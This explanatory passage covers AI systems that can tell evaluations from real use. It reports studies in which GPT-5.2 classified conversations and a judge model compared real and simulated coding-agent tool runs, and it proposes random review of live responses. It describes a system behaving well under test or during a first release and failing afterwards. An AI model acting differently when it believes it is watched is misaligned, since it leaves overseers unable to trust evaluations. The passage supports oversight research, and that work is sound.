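A system that can tell a test from real use can pass every test and still fail afterwards. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are encouraging, but a system needs only one reliable clue to tell them apart, and GPT-5.2 may have missed one.

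Tools are a likely source of clues, since a test can't let an unreleased agent change real files or send real messages. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared real and simulated runs, and mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original code and records of past tool replies, that rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

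An approver can avoid the problem by sampling from real use. After each response, a random draw determines whether a reviewer will read it, so the system can't predict which responses will be reviewed. Because some failures will reach users, this method is suitable only for a small first release where people can undo any harm. The system could also behave well until the first release is over, so the reviews have to continue for as long as the system is in use.
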